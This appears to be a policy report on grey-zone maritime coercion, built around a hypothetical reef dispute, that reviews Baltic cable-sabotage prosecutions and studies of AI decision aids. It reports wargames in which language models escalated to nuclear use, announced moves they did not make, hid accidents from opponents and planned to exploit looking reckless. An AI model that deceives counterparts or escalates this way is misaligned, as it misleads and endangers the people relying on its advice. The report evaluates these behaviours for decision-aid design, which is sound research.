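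On 25 December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged oil tanker carrying Russian cargo, dragged its anchor through Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The cable failed shortly before 12:30 p.m. According to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026), Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 3:20 p.m., and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The tanker continued for about 90 kilometres and cut four more cables before armed Finnish units boarded it by helicopter. Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months, and the cable's owners are seeking about €105 million from three of the tanker's officers.

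Finland therefore knew that something was wrong before most of the damage happened. An aid that immediately matched the failed cable with the ship above it and alerted a boarding team could have saved the other four cables. Nordic Warden has a similar purpose. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries led by Britain, activated it in January 2025 in response to the Estlink 2 damage. The British government's announcement, *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, describes AI that assesses data from a range of sources. According to UK Defence Journal, these include transponder positions, and the system tracks ships it rates as risky in real time and warns the members and NATO.

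The main problem after the boarding was jurisdiction, not evidence or willingness to prosecute. Finland had the ship, the crew and the anchor's path along the seabed, and its prosecutors brought charges. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers were guilty. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the court treated the damage as an "incident of navigation" under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries can prosecute for such an incident outside territorial waters. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, complained that ships whose flag state didn't care could now keep breaking cables without consequences.

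The Court of Appeal reversed most of this on 27 August 2026. It held that the offence had also taken place in Finland, where the damage had its effects, and that the events were not a maritime accident. It accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident, but not that the voyage after the false answer was accidental. An unnoticed loose anchor was a reasonable explanation before the radio call, but the call made the ship's conduct much easier to interpret. The court sent the case back for trial on its merits, but by then the three officers had left the country.

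A second case went faster. On 31 December 2025 Finland seized the cargo ship *Fitburg*, on its way from St Petersburg to Israel, on suspicion of damaging cables between Helsinki and Estonia. According to Perälä's *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?* (2026), the trial had to weigh whether the damage was an accident, a deliberate act or the result of a hidden technical fault. On 5 November 2026 the district court found that the captain and a crew member had acted intentionally. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the crew member to two years and ten months (gCaptain, *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member*, 2026). Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal.

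The ship had dragged a chain and part of an anchor for about 130 kilometres. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the chain and anchor crossed nine cables and a gas pipe, damaging two of the cables. The court also found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg. Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, adds that, according to the court, the anchor went down in Russian waters. The working lock counts against the technical-fault explanation, and ship-tracking software could not have detected it. An aid that rates ships from a distance can get inspectors on board sooner to look for evidence of intent.

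Even a firm verdict wouldn't fully settle who was responsible, because two sailors can act deliberately without orders from Moscow. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) notes that authorities in the region have blamed Russia for the damage to cables and pipelines. But before the verdict, Martin reported that officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas said their governments were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidental and that the Kremlin hadn't directed them. Both accounts could be right about different ships. If a state was behind any of the damage, prison sentences for sailors punish that state very little, though they may make other captains harder to recruit.

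In terms of Baliga and colleagues' model, careless shipping raises the rate of false alarms. Old tankers with poor crews drag anchors often enough that sabotage can pass for an accident. Governments could therefore strengthen deterrence by making accidents rarer, for example by inspecting anchors in port or turning away uninsured ships. Each remaining cable break would then be more suspicious, even without better software.

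It is hard to say whether any of this has deterred anyone. The *Fitburg* damaged two cables almost a year after Nordic Warden began and a year after Finland seized the *Eagle S*, so neither was enough to prevent it. But there is no record of ships that were deterred, and nothing can deter a crew from dropping an anchor by accident. The prison sentences are too recent to have had a visible effect.

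The evidence of success is better further north. *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters report carried by MarineLink in September, cites two unnamed Western officials who said that British, Norwegian and American forces had caught Russian submersibles near Svalbard that spring, practising with a new device for disabling cables without leaving traces. The allies tracked and confronted the vessels, which left without finishing the exercise. If the officials are right, detection worked because warships were there to act on it. The Russian crews also learned something about how well the allies can track them, and may try somewhere else.

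Greene, Kagan and colleagues (2026) argue in *War Without End* that Europe must act against Russia's covert campaign or keep letting Russia set the terms of escalation. The Baltic cases suggest that acting takes legal preparation as well as resolve. Finland was willing to board a tanker by helicopter but still spent 20 months establishing that its courts could hear the case. Osk would be wise to find out in peacetime which of its laws apply to an unmarked boat at four miles.

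### Publicity at sea

The Philippines has tested the value of publicity more thoroughly than any other country. On 6 February 2023, a Chinese coast guard ship shone a laser at a Philippine one near Second Thomas Shoal, where Philippine marines live on a grounded warship. The Philippine government published pictures, then made it a policy to publicize such incidents. Its coast guard has since released videos of collisions and water cannon use, often within hours, and taken journalists on its missions.

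Publicity can discourage encroachment in several ways. It makes denial harder, gives other governments a reason to help, and gives voters at home a reason to support spending on ships. Japan signed a defence pact with the Philippines in July 2024, and foreign navies have joined Philippine patrols. It is unclear how much of this is due to the videos. The United States and the Philippines had agreed on US access to four more bases a few days before the laser incident, so the alliance was already growing closer.

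The videos did not stop the violence. On 17 June 2024 Chinese coast guards with knives and axes stopped a supply mission to Second Thomas Shoal, and a Philippine sailor lost a thumb. Seventeen days earlier President Marcos had said publicly that if a wilful act killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war. Now everyone could watch the footage and ask how close this incident came to one. One senior official suggested it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. The defence secretary called it deliberate, and Marcos settled on deliberate but not an armed attack, which kept the incident below the threshold at which the alliance with the United States would apply. If the government had kept the video private, it would have had more time to decide.

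A month later the two countries reached an arrangement for supplying the marines. They negotiated it in private and never published the text. Supply missions over the following year passed without a similar clash. China may have agreed because the footage had embarrassed it or because the clash had frightened both sides, and the sequence of events fits either explanation. Meanwhile, China kept up the pressure elsewhere. In August 2025 a Chinese coast guard cutter chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal crashed into a Chinese warship, and Manila released the video. The footage was very embarrassing for China, but it still declared its nature reserve there the following month.

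Publicity can also weaken a defender by exposing inaction. If Osk lets a buoy pass and says nothing publicly, Verrin may suspect that Osk missed it or is preparing something. But if Osk publishes a photograph of the buoy and then does nothing, Verrin, Tarn and Osk's allies all know that Osk saw the buoy and accepted it. The public list of unanswered steps grows as the aid detects more and Osk publishes faster.

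A leader who fears looking weak may respond even when it is unwise. Political scientists call the penalty for making a public threat and backing down an audience cost. It can make threats more credible, because the opponent knows the leader will find it hard to retreat. But publicity can also make it hard for the opponent to retreat. Verrin's government might be willing to recall a captain who went too far if it could do so quietly, but find that impossible once the video has spread across the country. Governments have sometimes kept incidents secret for this reason. During the Korean War, the US government knew that Soviet pilots were flying against American aircraft and kept it secret, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war.

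Publishing can also replace a stronger response. Baliga and colleagues show that a new, weaker form of retaliation can undermine deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use it in place of a stronger one. Suppose Verrin loses 4 when Osk boards a boat and 0.5 when Osk publishes an embarrassing video. If Osk boards 30% of the boats and ignores the rest, Verrin's average loss is 1.2. If Osk publishes video of 80% and boards only 10%, it responds three times as often, but the average loss falls to 0.8. If it keeps boarding 30% and publishes video of another 60%, the loss rises to 1.5. Publishing therefore helps when Osk would otherwise have done nothing. An aid that can produce a captioned video within minutes makes publishing an easy choice both in those cases and in cases where Osk would otherwise have boarded.

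Osk also has to decide how much to reveal. A published image can show Verrin where the cameras are and what they can see, so Verrin may avoid them next time. Britain and Norway announced in April 2026 that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in the Arctic, but didn't say where it was or what the Russians were testing. Moscow could still tell that it had been watched, and the public had few details on which to base demands for a response.

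For a small step like the buoy, Osk could first send the photograph to Verrin's coast guard and say when it will publish it and what it will do then. If the buoy is gone by that date, neither government has to explain itself. If it's still there, Osk has to do what it said, so its cabinet should agree on the response before Osk sends the photograph.

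## Do AI recommendations favour escalation?

Language models sometimes favour escalation, but how often depends heavily on the goal, options and wording people give them. GPT-5.2 chose to launch nuclear weapons in almost every run of one experiment, but in less than 2% of its answers in another. Osk's navy could not use either figure to predict what an aid built on that model would recommend about a buoy.

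The worry that AI recommendations favour escalation dates from two 2024 studies of models that are now old. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from a list of 27 actions. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none calmed a conflict down over the course of a simulation. The worst was GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. Discover Magazine reports that it justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of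 the scenario changed.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne numbered the options by severity (a border incursion is 50 and a first tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, is 450), but the models saw only the descriptions.

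The table covers four of these levels and gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each one. Each model has 14 games, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
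| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into the game raised it to strategic nuclear war.

The paper reports two different results of 95%, which later accounts have mixed up. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 95% of them. At least one side also reached level 450, which the paper calls tactical nuclear use, in 95% of games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives the same figure for tactical use as the paper, but says that at least one side signalled in 95% of games rather than in all of them.

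The figure for tactical use may be too high, because the levels above 450 include two threats, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires anything. Payne reports three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If they came in three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true rate would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%, so nuclear use would still be common.

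GPT-5.2 escalated to level 450 much more often when it faced a deadline. In twelve games the scenario set a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, while the other nine had only a 40-turn limit. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its six without. Against other models, it won six of eight games with a deadline and lost all four without. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed, so deadlines did not make models in general more aggressive.

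It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 was reacting to the deadline, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, they were told that defeat meant the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

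### Concessions, forecasts and accidents

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of actions. When models backed down, they used less force but conceded nothing. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

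The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a five-point lead won the game. Strategic threats gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Even without the formula, a model could infer from the history which side was gaining. A person who wanted to win under these rules would have avoided concessions too. The rules may also help explain why threats worked so poorly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 14% or 18% of tactical strikes (the paper gives both figures).

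The models' forecasts of each other's moves were fairly good on average but missed some of the most important ones. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the severity scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate the severity of its opponents' moves, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. The opponent's action was at least 200 points more severe than forecast in 11% of GPT-5.2's forecasts, 8% of Gemini's and 6% of Claude's.

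In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, often threatening more than it carried out. Gemini used this pattern to forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then escalated to strategic nuclear war. Gemini's forecast was sensible given GPT-5.2's record, but that record came from turns when the deadline was still far off.

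These scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of small moves. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, and a formal protest is at 3 while a border incursion is at 50. A model that predicted a formal protest would therefore be counted as exact even if the opponent made a border incursion.

Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and some planned to benefit from looking reckless. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

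The opponents had little information, though, and it was usually reasonable for them to read a surprise as deliberate. Between levels 200 and 500, 70% of Claude's actions were more severe than it had announced. If about 10% of all its actions in that range were accidents, only about one in seven of the surprises was an accident. To tell which ones were accidents, an opponent would have needed an explanation from the other side and a reason to believe it. A credible explanation is also hard to get at the reef, because Verrin blames a drunken skipper whether or not there was one.

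### Games with more restraint

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected to find the same escalation but at first did not. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

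They ran each version only a few times, so chance could account for some of the difference. They also point out that their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since they had no assigned goals and no menu, and that they don't know which difference mattered. Their third version does suggest that models can turn to nuclear weapons without a menu that lists them.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates or pauses were the most common outcomes. Most of Payne's games, by contrast, ended in a knockout.

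An earlier paper by Payne, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), found hardly any escalation. Payne gave five models single decisions about a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a blocked trade route. The models could negotiate for a certain gain of 0.5 points, match the opponent's move for a 50% chance of 1 point, or escalate for a 25% chance of 2 points, so each option was worth 0.5 points on average. In more than 700 decisions in English, they escalated once. When the border dispute was in French, they escalated in 12 of 245 decisions (about 5%).

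A model that simply responded to incentives could have produced the results of both of Payne's experiments, although they seem to conflict. In the 2025 study, escalation gained nothing on average and failed three times out of four, and the model never met an opponent who could exploit its caution. In the 2026 games, the more severe action won ground.

Wording still mattered in the 2025 study. In the border dispute, models matched the opponent's move in 75% of decisions when the text described a loss to prevent and in about 32% when it described a gain to secure. People also tend to take more risks to avoid losses, as prospect theory predicts. When Payne removed the story and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the difference disappeared.

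### Asking again, and in other words

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable such answers are. The team comes from CSIS and Scale AI, which is building the Thunderforge planning tools and has an interest in how such models perform. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country the model advised. In some versions of the crisis scenarios, they also added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

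In crises, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. No model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its answers. The added sentences significantly raised the share recommending nuclear threats or use for three models, by at most 8 percentage points. The country being advised made a bigger difference. Averaged across models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

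The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers were the same for only 43% of crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers in the same headquarters could therefore get different advice from the same aid on the same question. Repeating the question would reveal this inconsistency, but a consistent answer isn't necessarily a cautious one. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

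A model can be more hawkish on some questions than on others. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in crises, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, but in one version Alpha was certain to win anyway, so launching was pointless.

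In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Languages other than English did not reliably reduce launches, however. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every run in French and Portuguese, and five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%, a change as large as most of the differences between languages. Results from testing an aid with one prompt may therefore not hold when it is deployed with a slightly different one.

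Users can use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' experiment. They scored every action from −2 for peacemaking to 60 for nuclear attack. They changed the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and added short instructions to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
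|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. The countries took about six nuclear actions across ten games when nothing was changed, and none with the de-escalation instruction.

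Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in such games is easy to reduce, but the results come from one small model and ten games per change. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

### Four explanations

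Panda and Reddie attribute escalatory recommendations to the models' training text, which they describe as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while the private meetings where they express doubts are absent from the training data. League and Dawson suspect that the goal assigned to the model is the cause. Other possible causes are the options it is given and the deadline.

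Three of these experiments included GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison. The model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, but launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and all eight with one. Some difference is expected, because a long game gives a model more chances to cross a threshold. At 2% a turn, a model would cross at least once in about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length of Payne's games with deadlines. That could explain the result without a deadline, but not the result with one.

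All three experiments used menus, so a menu alone can't explain the gap. Differences in goals fit the results better. Touchent's prompt set victory as the goal and made a launch free of risk, and Payne's games had winners and losers, whereas the benchmark called for a recommendation and had no scoring. Deadlines may also contribute by making defeat final, but the evidence for that comes from one model in one tournament.

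The training text still matters. Touchent kept the goal, the menu and the rules the same and changed only the language of reasoning, from English to Japanese, and the launch rate fell by more than half. A likely reason is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons differs from English writing. Claude's reasoning in Japanese mentioned moral costs that the prompt did not. League and Dawson also saw signs that models were repeating history books. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board.

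Training and goals are probably compatible explanations. A model has learned from accounts of careful diplomats as well as from strategists and board-game players, and the prompt affects which of them its answer resembles. In a 2025 study, Payne similarly suggests that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead models to answer like responsible officials. Later training on people's ratings may also make models less likely to recommend escalation. Payne thinks this training gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a strong enough reason can still overcome, but only OpenAI has the information to check this.

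Giving models a fixed list of options can leave out the conditional offers that diplomats use most, though it may not push models towards nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19% of crisis answers, but experts could match most of the alternatives the models proposed to an option already on the list. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions.

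### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose a test that uses one fixed version of a model and one scenario. The runs would vary in whether the player chooses from a menu or moves freely, and in whether the player is assigned a goal or sets one. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

Adding a deadline to half of the games, without changing anything else in the story, would give eight combinations. With 50 games of each, every comparison would be between two groups of 200, enough to estimate the average effect of a menu, a goal or a deadline to within about 10 percentage points. The combinations would also show whether a deadline has an effect only when the player has a goal. A further set of games could test whether models still escalate when the damage of war is subtracted from their score for winning ground.

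To test the influence of training text, researchers would have to change the model itself. They could take several copies of a model with public weights, train some further on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, and run all the copies through the same games.

Human experts should play the same versions. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and Payne's games had no human players, so neither study can show that models escalate more than people would. A government deciding whether to use an aid needs that comparison, because its staff also make mistakes.

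### From nuclear war to a buoy

Most of these experiments leave out what makes the reef difficult. Payne's players always knew who had acted and what they had done, and were unsure only about intentions and accidents. On Payne's scale, almost everything that has happened at the reef would fall between a formal protest and a border incursion. No option on it resembles escorting a supply boat or sending Verrin's coast guard a photograph. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, both would count as "no escalation", as would doing nothing. A model could therefore get a perfect score for restraint and still give Osk bad advice about the buoy.

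Osk would learn more from menus of actions like those in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares models with groups of students. In scenarios that include Taiwan and the Arctic, each player picks one economic, one security and one political action from options graded by severity.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) reports the closest large experiment to grey zone coercion. Eight models played six parties, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland, in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. When the prompt stressed possible American coercion, all eight models became more escalatory. When it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell back to nearly its usual level in the English-language games. But some increase in response to coercion may be right, because a decision aid that gave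 the same advice with and without coercion would serve a defender badly.

The sensitivity to wording probably does carry over to small choices. Osk's duty officer could tell an aid that Verrin has taken eight of the twelve miles around the reef, or that Osk still controls the last four and could use them to secure a lasting agreement. Both descriptions are accurate. If the aid behaved like the models in Payne's border dispute, it would recommend matching Verrin's move more than twice as often after the first description as after the second.

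Salami slicing makes this worse, because how an incident is described depends on the baseline. An aid whose baseline has been updated with last year's data may report that Verrin's boats are where they usually are. Since that report describes no loss, a language model given it is likely to suggest talks. If another report uses the original twelve-mile line, the same model may suggest sending cutters. Osk's cabinet should decide which baseline goes into the prompt, since that choice may affect the advice more than the choice of model does.

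### Restraint that an opponent can predict

An aid that never overreacts can also do damage. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 usually announced mild moves and then made them. Its opponents learned they could safely escalate, and it lost every game against another model. It often described this problem correctly in its reasoning but still chose restraint.

Payne's scoring makes this look worse than it was. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and one side lost about a tenth of the ground needed for defeat. Many governments would consider that the best result of the tournament. But it is also roughly the result Verrin is planning for at the reef.

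Predictable restraint is a bigger problem when the opponent can study the aid. If Osk uses a commercial model, Verrin may be able to buy the same one and ask it a thousand times what Osk should do about boats at five miles, at four and at three. Verrin's estimate would be imperfect, because it would not know Osk's prompts or secret reports, and Osk's officers might reject the advice. But Verrin could still learn, before sending any boats, roughly how large a step the model tends to advise tolerating. League and Dawson expect governments to seek this kind of knowledge about each other's models.

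The random variation between runs would not protect Osk. Unlike random inspections, it makes the response itself unpredictable, because an unstable aid may recommend different responses to the same boat.

An aid can also have both faults at different times, as GPT-5.2 did. Suppose Osk's aid recommends patience for a year, and Verrin's captains conclude that they can come within three miles. Then a minister demands a plan by six o'clock, an officer tells the aid that the reef will be lost without one, and the aid recommends ramming the boats. Verrin has crossed a threshold that it could not have discovered from anything that happened in the previous year. If Osk follows the advice, Verrin will have escalated inadvertently, and Osk's response will look like an unprovoked attack.

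Osk should therefore test any instruction to de-escalate on real encroachments as well as innocent approaches. Suppose the instruction reduces how often an aid recommends force from 30% to 10% for innocent boats, and from 80% to 40% for boats that are part of a campaign. As before, force against an innocent boat is a loss of 9 and letting a real campaign pass is a loss of 12. If 20 of every 100 approaches belong to a campaign, the instruction reduces Osk's total loss from 264 to 216. If 50 do, it raises the loss from 255 to 405. The instruction would improve the aid's escalation score in both cases.

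## Do people catch the aid's mistakes in a crisis?

People catch some of a decision aid's mistakes, mostly when they have evidence that did not come from the aid. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gets in their way. So does the opposite habit, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgement. If Osk's aid wrongly labels a fishing boat as a Verrin naval craft, an officer with automation bias may order a ramming. An officer with algorithm aversion may let a real naval craft pass even though the aid has labelled it correctly.

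### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

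After most answers, participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Supposedly, the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" in some rounds and was still in testing in others. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it should have disagreed with them about half the time. If few people switched when the adviser agreed with them, then they switched in a little under half of the disagreements.

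Participants with middling familiarity with AI relied on it most, switching their answers after 29% of its recommendations, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Participants followed the well-tested human slightly more often than the well-tested algorithm, and followed the algorithm more often only when both were still in testing.

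These figures measure reliance, which isn't always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing would be sensible to switch after hearing that a well-tested algorithm disagrees. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants couldn't have known that. The 29% shows who is easiest to sway, but it isn't a rate of automation bias.

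People also switched about 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. In three online experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found a stronger version of this pattern, in which people relied more on algorithms than on other people as the task grew harder. Osk's officers would probably also rely more on the aid on a foggy night, when its data is also at its worst.

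### Future officers

The earlier survey tested members of the public, who don't run operations rooms. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 survey respondents who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

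The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, but those percentages also count the rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that the civilians followed its advice 18.2% of the time. The estimate for the cadets is 8.3%, even though they were future officers and had the evidence in front of them.

Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the difference hardly mattered to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably help, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians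 had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had seen a chatbot make something up.

The paper's result on distrust is less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. But it counts anyone who did not switch to the correct answer as having rejected the advice, which seems to include people who already had the correct answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and in many of those the cadet and the AI would have agreed.

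### What distrust costs

Distrust matters however common it really is, because an officer can catch nearly all of an aid's errors and still make its results worse. Suppose that one of Osk's officers identifies boats correctly 80% of the time and the aid 90%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 boats, on average, both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the aid is right on 18 and the officer on 8.

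If the officer resists wrong advice 92% of the time, roughly as the cadets did, but also rejects half of the correct advice, the officer gets about 88 boats right. Osk would have got 90 right by following the aid blindly. To beat the aid, this officer would have to accept about 60% of its correct advice. Telling officers to be more sceptical could therefore reduce accuracy, unless it also helped them tell good advice from bad.

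This sum gives all errors equal weight, which Osk would not. An officer who mainly rejects warnings that a boat is hostile will misidentify more boats but ram fewer fishermen. Verrin would benefit because more of its boats would get through.

### Professionals in simulated crises

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) tested more experienced people. According to the VCU Wilder School, he ran two large simulations in which military and policy professionals handled a crisis without AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with an AI that had authority to act. When the AI had authority in several areas, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis.

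That weakens the hope that officials will be careful with AI because it is new. The extra caution appeared where the machine could act by itself, but Osk's aid only advises. Osk's ministers may read the aid's page about a boat no more carefully than any other page.

AI on the other side can also change how people behave. In another of Whyte's experiments, described by the VCU Wilder School, emergency and security professionals hesitated and doubted themselves more when an attack was entirely AI-driven than when human hackers were behind it. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examines how AI affects military decisions in a crisis. A Cato Institute notice of a talk by Lin-Greenberg summarises survey experiments in which American national security practitioners' decisions changed significantly when either their own side or a rival used AI. A significant change could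 mean more caution or less, so there is reason to expect Verrin's use of AI to affect decisions at the reef, but not to expect a particular reaction. Carnegie Endowment (2024), which devised an exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, also suggested that an AI adviser would affect American decisions more if Washington knew its adversaries had one.

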